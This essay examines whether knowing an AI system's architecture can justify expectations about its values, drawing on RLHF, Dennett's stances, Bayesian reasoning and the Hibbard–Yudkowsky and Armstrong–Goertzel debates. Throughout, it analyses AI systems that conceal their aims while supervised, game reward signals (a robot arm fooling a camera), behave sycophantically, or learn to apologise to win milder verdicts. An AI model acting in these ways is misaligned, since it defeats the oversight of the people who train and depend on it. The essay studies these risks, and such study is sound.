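# Can knowledge of an AI system's architecture justify expectations about its values?

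## Two kinds of evidence about what a machine values

Evidence about what an AI system values can come from its observed behaviour or from knowledge of its architecture, meaning how it works. In a 2012 online discussion, *The challenges of bringing up AIs*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong objected that raising an AI through human feedback projects a child's mind onto an alien system. Ben Goertzel, a developer of the AI system OpenCog, replied that his confidence came from understanding the specific architecture.

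Suppose a hospital pharmacy asks an AI system several times a day which medicines to order. Pharmacists approve or reject every answer, and the developer uses their verdicts to adjust the system. After a year, the pharmacists have approved the last thousand answers. The hospital now wants the system to place the orders itself, at night, with a larger budget and nobody checking. Will it keep ordering what patients need?

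The record gives some reason to think so, but all of it comes from days when a pharmacist was going to check. A system could have produced that record because it aims to keep patients supplied, because it aims to win the pharmacists' approval, or because it has some other aim that it can pursue only once the checks end.

A system's values, or goals, are what it acts to bring about or protect, including in situations its training did not cover. A system can have values in this sense without consciousness or feeling. A good record is not enough to show that it has them, because a hospital cannot predict what a system will protect at night, when no one is reviewing it, from a pattern that holds only under review.

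### Behavioural feedback

Behavioural feedback means training or judging a system by how people respond to what it does, without looking at how it produces the behaviour. The pharmacists' verdicts are an example.

The best-known method for training on such verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training) and then adjust it to act as an assistant (post-training), which is the stage where they use RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. First, developers train the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it replies to a question where a raw text predictor might just continue the text. Second, people compare alternative answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward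 model, which gives any piece of text a single score. Third, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. RLHF is now only one part of post-training, alongside imitation of good examples and training on tasks whose answers a program can check. AI models also supply much of the feedback that people once gave. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs about a dollar or more, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent.

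In this basic recipe, the reward model scores the text of an answer, regardless of why the model gave it. The score is a stand-in for what people want. Lambert describes how, when training pushes too hard on this stand-in, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers, as measured by separate tests, peaks and then falls. Some models learn to give long, confident answers that score well without helping users. Preference data that favours supportive answers over accurate ones can also encourage sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it praised a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet.

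Users could at least see that failure. If a system's aims differed from its raters' aims and the difference wasn't visible, the system would get the same scores as a well-meaning one.

### Anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human mental traits to something that is not human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) distinguishes this literal sense from common usage in animal research, where the word implies that the attribution is mistaken. In the literal sense, anthropomorphism is an error only when the attribution lacks adequate grounds. But people attribute minds on very thin grounds. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a silent animation of faceless geometric shapes moving around, and the viewers told stories about the shapes' intentions.

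Even a real mind can be hard to infer from behavior. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan described a fox terrier, Tony, who got out of the garden by lifting the gate latch with his head. Tony may have understood that lifting the latch would open the gate, or he may have associated the latch with the street and pushed at it without knowing how it worked. Morgan's rule for such cases, now known as Morgan's Canon, was never to credit an animal with a higher mental faculty where a lower one would explain the action.

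The rule guards against wrongly attributing a trait, but not against wrongly denying one. The primatologist Frans de Waal uses the word "anthropodenial" for ruling out in advance that humans and animals share a trait, and the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss argue that wrongly denying a trait is no better than wrongly attributing it. So a critic cannot refute the hospital's confidence just by calling it anthropomorphic. The system may well protect patients' interests, but the hospital needs a reason to think so other than the system's resemblance to a conscientious colleague.

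### What "knowing the architecture" can mean

People who offer such a reason often say that they know the architecture. They may mean three different things by it.

**Knowledge of the design** is what an engineer can know from the architecture before the system has learned anything. Architecture in the strict sense is the fixed structure of a system's components and their connections. Some older AI designs had an explicit goal store, a place in the program where an engineer could write or read a goal. In a neural network, the architecture is the layout of layers. Training then sets the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does. An engineer who knows only the layout of the pharmacy's network does not yet know whether it will learn to serve patients or to please pharmacists.

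**Knowledge of the training process** covers how data, reward and the learning algorithm change a system. If the pharmacists rejected answers that risked a shortage and accepted wasteful ones, the developer can expect the system to order too much. Details like this can matter as much as the algorithm. In late 2023 Anthropic's model Claude 2.1 refused to explain how to "kill" Python processes on a server, which means stopping running programs. Lambert thinks it inaccurate to blame the training method alone for such refusals. The developers' guidelines for choosing data and the instructions given to the model in use also shaped them. Someone who knew only the algorithm might not have predicted the refusals.

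**Inspection of the trained system** means examining what training has produced inside it, such as stored goals, weights or activations (the numbers a network computes while handling a particular input). An inspector at the pharmacy might look for an internal signal that tracks whether a pharmacist will review the order, then test whether the recommended quantities change with that signal.

The debate often shifts between these two kinds of evidence. In *The challenges of bringing up AIs*, Goertzel moved from understanding OpenCog's architecture to claims about how teaching would shape the system, and then to a proposal for checking the goals in a young system's memory. Each of these claims needs its own support. A blueprint that includes a goal store shows an engineer where to look for the system's goals after teaching, but not what those goals will be.

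### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to relate knowledge of a mechanism to talk about its goals. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines someone trying to predict the next move of a chess-playing computer, and describes three strategies or "stances":

- From the **physical stance**, the predictor applies the laws of nature to the machine's actual physical state and traces the effects of each input until a move comes out. This would work in principle, but the number of variables makes it hopeless in practice. It is useful mainly for breakdowns: an unplugged computer will not reply.
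- From the **design stance**, the predictor relies on knowledge of the machine's functional design, including its program, and follows the instructions to the move. The prediction holds as long as every part does its job.
- From the **intentional stance**, the predictor credits the computer with information about the board and the goal of winning, and then works out the most rational move.

Dennett wrote that the best chess computers of his day had become too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine as a rational player. He did not think this committed anyone to a view on whether the computer really had beliefs and desires, since the calculation gives the same result either way.

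The intentional stance assumes more than the design stance. Predictions from both can fail when a system malfunctions, but intentional predictions also fail when the design is poor, because they assume a design that is optimal for some goal. Dennett therefore expected the intentional stance to be useful where there is reason to believe the design is optimal and the other stances are impractical. His example is a distant planet full of unfamiliar creatures. If they evolved by natural selection, an observer can assume that they respond to their surroundings in ways that favour survival and propagation, and can begin to ascribe beliefs and desires to them. Dennett called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", which attributes rationality, perception and action to the creatures but not human tastes and attitudes. He thought it was a tricky question whether they would share any of our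 particular desires.

Dennett acknowledged a circularity in the method. An observer infers a creature's desires from its actions by assuming certain beliefs, and infers its beliefs by assuming certain desires. When a prediction fails, people usually revise their view of what the agent knew or wanted before they doubt its rationality. Dennett anchored the interpretation in the creature's need to survive, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption of optimal design.

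In the pharmacy case, the thousand answers supply the regularities. Natural selection has given the system no needs, so for the rest of its evidence the hospital must rely mostly on the design, and it has to ask what that design is optimal *for*. This is easy to answer for a chess computer, because its programmers built it to win at chess. But when a system has learned from verdicts, its record fits both a design that excels at supplying patients and one that excels at winning approval. To predict from the intentional stance what the system will do on the unsupervised night, the hospital needs something in the design, the training or the trained state that picks out the right goal. Armstrong and Goertzel disagree about whether anyone has such evidence, and so about when the design stance can support the intentional one.

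Neural networks make this harder because it is difficult to take the design stance towards them. For Dennett, a design divides a system into parts with functions, and a diagram with no information about functions is not a design. A bare layout of layers is close to such a diagram where values are concerned. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while saying that it wants to win takes only a few words.

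Later attempts to formalise the stances mathematically have mostly focused on the physical and intentional stances. Orseau and colleagues ignore the design stance, as does *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), which defines when a physical system counts as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many different ways. If that is right, more than one interpretation may fit the pharmacy system's behaviour.

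### Bayes' rule and the tied case

Orseau and colleagues judge from behaviour alone whether a system is an "agent" that pursues a goal or a "device" that merely reacts. In their simulation, a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. An agent heads for one balloon, with occasional errors. A device chooses each move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The program computes how probable the observed path would be under each description, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is. The method can distinguish a triangle that follows walls from one that seeks a balloon because they tend to take different paths.

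For two competing hypotheses, Bayes' rule has a convenient odds form:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the ratio of one hypothesis's probability to the other's before the evidence is considered, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Orseau and colleagues treat the agent and device hypotheses as equally probable before the evidence, so the likelihood ratio alone determines the posterior odds.

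Now take two hypotheses about the pharmacy system. "Friendly" means that it aims to keep patients supplied. "Concealing" means that it has a different aim and gives good answers for as long as someone checks them. Let the prior odds be 9 to 1 in favour of friendly; this number and those that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Both hypotheses predict a good answer under review with the same probability. The likelihood ratio for one good answer is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 9 to 1. A thousand good answers multiply the odds by 1 a thousand times:

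9/1 × 1¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9/1

Another year of the same checks would not help either. Philosophers call this condition underdetermination: the available evidence fits two or more hypotheses equally well. (Formal work from 2018 onwards proves a more general result about behaviour and values.)

The tie depends on perfect concealment. If a concealing system gave itself away once in every thousand answers on average, and a friendly one never gave a bad answer, the concealing system would get through a thousand answers without a slip about 37 per cent of the time. A clean record would then raise the odds that the system is friendly from 9:1 to roughly 24:1. So the pharmacists' checks help detect a clumsy deceiver, but they become less useful as the system gets better at working out what its reviewers want to see.

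Only a better-grounded prior, or evidence that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, can change the odds. Suppose the developer had studied many systems with the same design and training and found that one in a hundred concealed its values. The odds would start at 99 to 1 against concealment, and the thousand good answers would not change them. Even a sincere feeling of familiarity with the architecture would not justify the same odds.

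An appeal to simplicity, in the spirit of Morgan's Canon, may not make up for a lack of such knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers see no reason why a simpler explanation of animal behaviour should be more likely to be true, and researchers disagree about which explanation is simpler. When chimpanzees in experiments took account of what a competitor could see, one camp thought the simpler explanation was that they understood seeing, while the other thought it was that they had only learned to read behaviour. Someone who calls "friendly" the simpler hypothesis about the pharmacy system would likewise have to explain by what measure it is simpler, and why being simpler by that measure makes a hypothesis more likely to be true.

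Inspection can supply evidence that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Suppose that an internal signal for "a pharmacist will review this" affects the recommended quantities in 80 per cent of concealing systems and 10 per cent of friendly ones. If the inspector finds such a signal, the likelihood ratio is 10 to 80, and the odds that the system is friendly fall from 9 to 1 to about even. If a reliable search finds none, the ratio is 90 to 20 and the odds rise to about 40 to 1. These results depend on the two percentages. A friendly system might also respond to an upcoming review, for instance by leaving a safety margin when no one will catch its mistakes, and the inspector needs to know how often that happens before giving the finding much weight.

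## 2001 to 2008: Hibbard's plan to train machines on human happiness

The idea of teaching a machine its values from human reactions is older than RLHF. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published a version of it in 2001. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), criticised it in 2006 and 2008. They disagreed about what a learning system learns from its examples, and about whether greater intelligence would correct mistakes in what it learned.

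### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, wanted an alternative to laws such as Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for robots, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Laws are ambiguous and somebody has to judge how they apply, and Hibbard worried about a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. He thought that intelligence depends on learning, and that learning needs values to mark which behaviour to repeat. In animals these include eating and avoiding pain. He wanted to give machines a different value, unconditional love for all humans, and set out how to do it:

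1. Engineers build relatively simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language.
2. They hard-wire the result into more complex machines as an innate value. Human happiness then reinforces a machine's behaviour, and human unhappiness discourages it.
3. The complex machines learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs learn to predict share prices, and treat the predictions as values too. Engineers can add predictions of health and wealth.

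Hibbard saw some of the plan's dangers himself. A machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he warned against reducing its values to a single number. He wanted machines to follow the example of a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any values that served their own interests.

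Although Hibbard took his model from human families, his confidence did not depend on machines resembling people. He wrote that they would have "the natures we give them" and not human ones. He based this claim on the design, reasoning that whoever builds the reward decides the machine's values. But the most important component, the happiness recogniser, is learned. Engineers decide that the machine will value whatever the recogniser identifies as happiness, but what it identifies depends on what it learned from its examples. RLHF has a similar structure, with the reward model in the recogniser's place.

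### The smiley-face objection and the tank story

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He asked whether a network that had learned to recognise smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class. If it did, a superintelligence with that network as its built-in value might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, because they would take far fewer resources to make than happy people and the network would score them just as highly.

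Yudkowsky told a story about the US Army to show that networks make such mistakes, and repeated it two years later in his essay *Magical Categories* (2008). In that version, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classified all 100 photographs they had kept back as a test. When the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

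Yudkowsky warned in the essay that the story might not be true. In a footnote to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a reprint of the chapter, he said he could not find a first-hand report. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who searched for one, concludes in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that the events probably never happened. The versions Branwen collected differ on almost everything, including the decade, the nationality of the tanks and whether the sun was out when the army photographed them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had published the story by 1992 and already called it a legend.

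Some real research lay behind the tank story. In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal worked on a system for finding tanks in aerial photographs, and he recalled that it worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested at the end that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen thinks people repeated this suggestion until they took it for a finding.

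The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich described a real failure of this type. His students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that influence the answer, showed that its answers depended on the bubbles rather than the insects. The accuracy had misled the team until they inspected the trained system.

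Such failures are often partial. Branwen cites a 2011 experiment by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros in which a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57 to 36 per cent when they moved it from one collection of images to another. The tank failure in its original form is also less likely now. Engineers commonly even out the brightness of images before training, and the layout of convolutional networks, a standard design for vision, favours edges and shapes over average brightness. In this case knowledge of the architecture does justify an expectation about what a network will learn, but only about one shortcut in one kind of task.

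### The letters of June 2006

Hibbard replied to the draft on a public mailing list, and he and Yudkowsky exchanged five letters in ten days. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never proposed using networks like the army's. He also said that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers would be able to build a system that recognized human expressions better than any person could and would not be fooled by a smiley face.

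Hibbard had also changed his design in a 2004 paper, replacing the hard-wired recogniser with one that keeps learning. One set of processes learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and agreement from the people it currently recognises reinforces what it learns. Another set learns how to act, and its reward is human happiness as the first set recognises it.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that the problem applied to learning from labelled examples in general, and that Hibbard had not shown any algorithm that avoided it. He argued that even a network the size of a galaxy could have made the same mistake about the tanks, and that it would look foolish only to someone who knew which outcome the programmers wanted. The machine would not read through its code, notice the programmers' error and return the code to them, because, as Yudkowsky wrote, "The AI *is* the code." Early on, the machine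 would be unable to fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody would have reason to correct it for doing so. Once it was able to, a vast number of molecular smiles would outweigh its makers' frowns.

On 7 June Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting that reinforcement learning (learning from reward and punishment) would fail to produce intelligence, or that it would produce intelligence but fail to make it friendly. Hibbard classed the tank network as a failure of intelligence. He thought the smiley-face machine was a confused example, generally brilliant but absurdly stupid at recognising people. He repudiated hard-wired recognition and asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger design, in which the machine would recognise emotions as accurately as any human and keep relearning how to do so. It would give unhappiness more weight than happiness, and it would count the dead as maximally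 unhappy, which would remove any motive to kill unhappy people.

Yudkowsky replied on 12 June that he meant a failure of friendliness. He distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them the way somebody wants. Any network can tell a smiley face from a human smile, because the two images contain different pixels, but the images do not determine whether both count as examples of "smile". Suppose the training data contains three human smiles, labelled "plus", and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, labelled "minus". A rule that accepts only human smiles fits these labels, and so does a rule that also accepts smiley faces. The programmers have the first rule in mind, but the machine may have learned the second. Yudkowsky thought the danger lay in not understanding *how* the system was classifying the first examples before it met very different ones. He dismissed Hibbard's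 added conditions as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

In the last letter, on 15 June, Hibbard said that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one primitive algorithm. Reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, and many algorithms can solve it, including some that nobody has discovered. Hibbard believed that human brains use reinforcement learning, and people broadly agree about what counts as human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it was reinforced for agreeing with them. In a public summary, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to distinguish a smiley face from a person.

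Hibbard was right that a failure in one type of network does not prove that every possible learner would fail. Yudkowsky had shown only that the examples allow the mistake, not that a machine would make it. But the charge of contradiction does not hold for the 2001 design. Hibbard's own summary describes reinforcement learning as separating a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. In 2001 he proposed to train the recogniser on simple machines and then leave it unchanged. If the machine later became more intelligent, it would get better at achieving its motives, but the old recogniser would still control the reward.

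The 2004 design avoids this problem because the recogniser keeps learning. But it learns from human agreement, and a capable machine might also manufacture the signs of agreement. Yudkowsky imagined tiny molecular speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" To rule these out, the machine would already need the right idea of what counts as agreement from a person. In his *if* clause, Hibbard assumes that engineers have given it this idea.

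### "Magical Categories"

In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky turned the objection into an argument about learning in general. He counted the ways a learner could sort black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. A category can include or exclude each image, so the number of possible categories is 2 raised to the power 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

In a smaller case with three pixels, there are 8 possible images and 2⁸, or 256, ways to divide them into accepted and rejected. Each label halves the number of divisions that still fit, so after a teacher has labelled five images, 8 divisions remain. For each unlabelled image, four of these divisions accept it and four reject it, so the labels alone give the learner no reason to accept or reject it. The learner's choice depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to settle on some solutions rather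 than others that fit the examples equally well. This is the same underdetermination that arises with hidden aims, applied here to categories.

Yudkowsky then argued that the categories people care about are particularly hard to convey, because their boundaries depend on many values. His example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long public dispute. A machine shown pictures of every living and dead person in ancient Greece still could not work out whether switching off her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was in her condition, so the considerations that matter in her case would not have affected how anyone labeled the pictures.

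He accused Hibbard of two anthropomorphic errors. The first was underestimating how complicated a human category is, because people are unaware of the reasoning behind it. The second was assuming that any intelligent being would find a plan stupid if it ranked low by Hibbard's own values. The "magical category" of the title is a simple word, such as "good", that a designer expects to convey the full complexity of a human category to the machine.

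Shane Legg, later a co-author of *Agents and Devices*, objected in the comments under the essay. He agreed that happy faces were too shallow a goal. But he thought that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligence would not mistake faces for happy people and fill the world with them. It might still fill the world with faces if that were its goal. Legg's point rules out one explanation of the disaster, but Hibbard's 2001 machine could still cause it, because a machine rewarded for faces has every reason to keep making them even if it can distinguish them from happiness.

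The counting argument shows that a learner's preferences among categories matter, but not which preferences a given learner has. The philosopher Colin Allen made a related complaint in a commentary published with *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted to know how superhuman AI would be built before assessing its dangers, because a system built on explicit reasoning would probably fail in different ways from one built on implicit, bottom-up processes. Yudkowsky had not said how to begin building a friendly machine.

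### Understanding a value and being moved by it

Neural networks generalise much better than the count of possible categories might suggest, and critics of the essay take this as evidence that their inductive biases are favourable. They also point to a joke in which Yudkowsky ridiculed the idea of making a chess player by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. In 2016 DeepMind reported that a network from its Go program AlphaGo, which had learned from expert games and then from playing against itself, won 85 per cent of its games against a strong search-based program without searching ahead. This shows that a network can learn a category like "good move" to a degree that the essay treated as fanciful. It doesn't show that a trained network was sufficient on its own, because the full AlphaGo system also used search.

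Language models are closer to the original dispute. One critic asked a language model about the molecular smiley faces and got the reply that making them would not be a good thing to do. Such models are trained on an enormous amount of human argument, including argument about life support, so their training data contains many of the considerations that pictures from ancient Greece would lack. They could still go wrong on a moral question that nobody has argued about yet.

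Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that he never doubted an advanced AI would understand what people want, and that the difficulty is getting it to care. Understanding a value means being able to tell which outcomes satisfy it and predict what people who hold it would say, whereas caring about it means choosing actions because they satisfy it. The pharmacy system could predict exactly which orders would leave patients without medicine and still place them.

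The 2008 text partly supports each side. The critics can cite Yudkowsky's statement that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he meant conveying the boundaries of categories like "good" that no training data can fully mark out. He contrasted this with the novice's belief that the problem is to coerce an AI that would rather follow its own desires. Taken at face value, the passage means that the machine will have the wrong aim because its teachers could not convey the right category. It is hard to read it as a claim that the machine will know what is good and not care. Evidence that networks learn human categories from ordinary data therefore counts against the passage's claim.

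The essay also offers support for the defenders. It supposes that Hibbard succeeds completely, so that the machine's idea of a smile matches his for every possible human face. At first the machine behaves well, while pleasing its programmers is the only way it can produce smiles. Once it is powerful enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles and starts making copies. Its perfect grasp of the category does not prevent this. The machine is not indifferent to the category it learned, since it pursues smiles with total dedication, but it ignores the happiness that smiles were supposed to indicate. The letter of 12 June 2006 supports the defenders more directly. In it, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell smiley faces from human smiles, but denied that this would make it classify them as its makers wished.

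The essay contains two arguments. The first is that teachers will struggle to convey a complex human category through examples. For familiar cases, this looks much weaker than it did in 2008. The second is that a machine's understanding can improve without changing what it aims at. This does not depend on networks being bad learners, and correct answers from a language model do not refute it.

Matthew Barnett, a critic who accepts part of this, asks in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* whether GPT-4 should have changed the views of Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI. He says he is not accusing them of having thought that AIs would fail to understand human values, which is a common caricature of their position. The critics' better argument is about timing. Hibbard needed a good recogniser before anyone had a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky doubted that a machine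 could learn the right category in its "childhood". If a model that is still under human control can distinguish good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person, engineers could use its judgements as the reward in a later system, which would make the smiley-face mistake unlikely.

This would improve Hibbard's first step and leave the second uncertain. Branwen describes a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues that resembles the whole plan on a small scale. They trained one network to predict human evaluations of a simulated robot arm, and used its predictions to reward the arm. The arm learned to stop between the camera and its target, where it only appeared to have reached it. This error didn't require any confusion about categories, since people watching through that camera could make the same mistake. Lambert describes a similar gap between score and quality in language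 models.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky also both assumed that a machine will pursue whatever its reward measures. Some critics deny that present training methods produce such machines. If they are right, a machine is less likely to pursue smiles that are easy to produce, but Hibbard's hope of inferring a system's values from its reward also fails.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett considers whether GPT-4 might merely understand or predict human morality without caring about it. He calls this logically possible but less plausible than the simpler explanation that alignment generalises well, as many properties of machine-learning models do and as one might expect from a human. GPT-4's answers alone cannot support this conclusion, because a system that only understood morality could give the same ones, so Barnett's preference must rest on the prior odds. Knowledge of how machine-learning models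 usually generalise is relevant to those odds because it is knowledge of the training process. The comparison with a human needs a further reason to think that humans and models learn values alike.

Yudkowsky now puts less weight on the problem of conveying a category to an AI. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* summarises the worry in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. Training may leave an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour, and those drives may lead to catastrophe when the system becomes more powerful or meets unfamiliar inputs. Such an AI could pass any test of whether it can tell a smile from a smiley face. The essay accepts that the concern has real force but treats it as less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for systems of intermediate capability.

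## 2012: Armstrong's objection and Goertzel's reply

The idea of bringing up a machine is older than Hibbard's plan. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that programmers stop trying to imitate an adult mind and instead write a simpler "child machine" for a teacher to educate. He guessed that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. He also expected the teacher to know very little about what was going on inside the machine.

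The proposal still has supporters. Rini (2017), in *Raising good robots*, describes parenting as a method people already have for teaching morals to alien intelligences, and asks whether it would work on robots. Manila Bulletin's *Raise a child, not a god* (2025) blames the failings of current AI on developers who tried to build adults straight away.

In December 2012, researchers met in Oxford for AGI-12, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Some designers there wanted to keep an AGI safe by raising it among people and giving it the kind of feedback that children get. Armstrong responded during the conference with *The challenges of bringing up AIs*.

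### Armstrong's four cases

Armstrong thought it obvious that upbringing would fail on an AGI that was already clever and had its own values. It would pretend to share its teachers' values until it no longer needed to. The designers hoped to start earlier, with a machine too limited to pretend, and give it good values before it grew up. Armstrong also mentioned a more cautious version of their position: upbringing will probably fail, but it is still more likely to work than writing friendliness into the machine from the top down.

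His objection was that people have a theory of children's minds, which comes from evolution, culture and the experience of raising them. A teacher who sees an AGI behave like a well-behaved child will apply that theory to it and expect it to become a moral adult. But nobody knows how alien the AGI's mind is, or whether the feedback is reinforcing the right thing. Armstrong said that the designers needed some way to distinguish four cases:

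- **Friendly:** the training is making the AGI friendly.
- **Concealing:** the training is teaching the AGI to lie and hide what it wants.
- **Changeable:** the AGI will behave completely differently once it leaves the setting in which people train it, test it and come to trust it.
- **Miscategorising:** the AGI forms the wrong categories, for instance of what counts as "human" or "suffering", because it lacks knowledge that people share and find too obvious to teach.

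The hospital pharmacy's system could have its thousand approved answers in any of these cases. A changeable system, unlike a concealing one, doesn't have to hide anything. It might order sensibly only because its budget has always been small, and nobody, including the system, has any record of what it does with a large one. A miscategorising system might work hard to supply every patient but count only people in hospital beds as patients, so that outpatients go without. Hibbard and Yudkowsky had argued mostly about miscategorisation, and solving that problem would leave the other two unsolved.

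Commenters on the post disagreed about whether upbringing is a good model even for humans. One pointed out that nobody has a particularly reliable process for producing friendly children. Another added that if we could reliably screen out the unfriendly ones, we would have friendly politicians. A third argued that society already brings up its machines, since cars have acquired air bags and blenders safety lids. In those cases engineers changed their designs in response to public feedback, but the machines themselves learned nothing, so the examples are poor evidence about a machine that forms its own values from feedback.

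### Goertzel's argument

Goertzel replied in the comments. He had founded the AGI conference series, and he and the Singularity Institute already knew each other's views: Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, had gone over their agreements and disagreements that January, when Luke Muehlhauser was the institute's executive director. Goertzel's reply to Armstrong can be set out in steps:

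1. Most people who want to bring up an AGI have some understanding of the architecture they intend to teach.
2. Goertzel understands OpenCog's architecture, which differs from the human one in many significant ways.
3. From that understanding, he expects that if people taught an OpenCog system to be loving and ethical, it would very likely become so, by broad human standards.
4. An expectation based on how a system works is not based on the system's resemblance to a child.
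5. The charge of anthropomorphism therefore fails. Critics should discuss the specific architectures or offer a principled counter-argument.

He conceded that nobody, as far as he knew, claimed to have an airtight proof that the approach would work.

This is a fair defence against the accusation of anthropomorphism, at least if Goertzel was right about where his confidence came from, but it gives other people little reason to share that confidence. The argument depends on the third step, and Goertzel did not name any feature of OpenCog that would make lessons in kindness effective. He described the proponents' grounds in guarded terms, as "the feeling of having a mix of intuitive and rigorous understanding". Nobody had yet taught a finished OpenCog and compared the result with such a forecast.

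A commenter found Goertzel's reply logical but remained suspicious, because many AI researchers recommended upbringing for *other* architectures too. If these expectations came from knowledge of the architecture, they would likely differ from one architecture to another. When the builders of very different machines all expect kind teaching to produce a kind machine, they may be relying on the picture of a child more than they realise. This is only a suspicion, because the designs might have shared some relevant feature, though in that case the proponents should have been able to say what it was.

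### Armstrong's rejoinder

Armstrong's answer focused on the people who teach the AGI rather than the people who build it. In all the proposed methods, the AGI forms its values partly by acting and getting a response from a human. That human has to interpret the action using some theory of the AGI's mind, which Armstrong thought was nearly certain to be anthropomorphic. Experience with the AGI would help only up to a point, because people do not fully understand even each other.

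Suppose the pharmacy system places a bad order and then prints an apology. The pharmacist takes the apology for remorse and gives a milder verdict. Even if the developer knows that the system has nothing like remorse, that verdict still goes into the training data, and the system learns that apologizing leads to milder verdicts. Goertzel's knowledge of OpenCog would not by itself prevent this, because he would not be giving all the feedback.

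As Armstrong saw it, the proponents had a problem that they could not solve by writing code, and they claimed to understand its structure well enough to be "reasonably sure that anthropomorphic interactions will solve it". He expected anyone making that claim to have studied the dangers of anthropomorphism, and to put the argument in formal logic or code as far as possible. He also suggested testing designers who want an AGI to love us by asking them to describe the behaviour they expect, and explain why the code would acquire it from these interactions, without using the word "love" or a close synonym. If they can't, they are relying on an understanding of love that humans share but have never formalised, and hoping that the machine will happen to acquire the same one.

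Parents would fail this test too, since they raise loving children without being able to define love. That usually doesn't matter, because the child already has much of what the definition would have to contain. The designers of an AGI have to say where that content will come from. Armstrong ended by asking Goertzel which parts of OpenCog would distinguish between the four cases and select the friendly one. This was a more modest request than requiring a complete definition of love before anyone may teach a machine, which would be unreasonable.

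Goertzel agreed that this was worth working out. He said he and his team were too busy finishing OpenCog to write careful arguments about what the finished system would do, but that he would try to sketch a couple of examples when he had time. Meanwhile he offered "a very rough indication", which was about how OpenCog stores its goals.

### Reading a goal from OpenCog's memory

OpenCog is an open-source framework for building AI systems, first released in 2008. Goertzel did most of the design work on OpenCog Prime, an architecture for controlling robots and virtual characters. The system keeps its knowledge in the AtomSpace, a network of nodes and links. A node can represent a concept, an object or a goal, and a link represents a relation between nodes. Goals have nodes of their own, called GoalNodes. ImplicationLinks run to them from combinations of a context and an action, and each link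 has a probability:

**(context and action) → goal, with probability *p***

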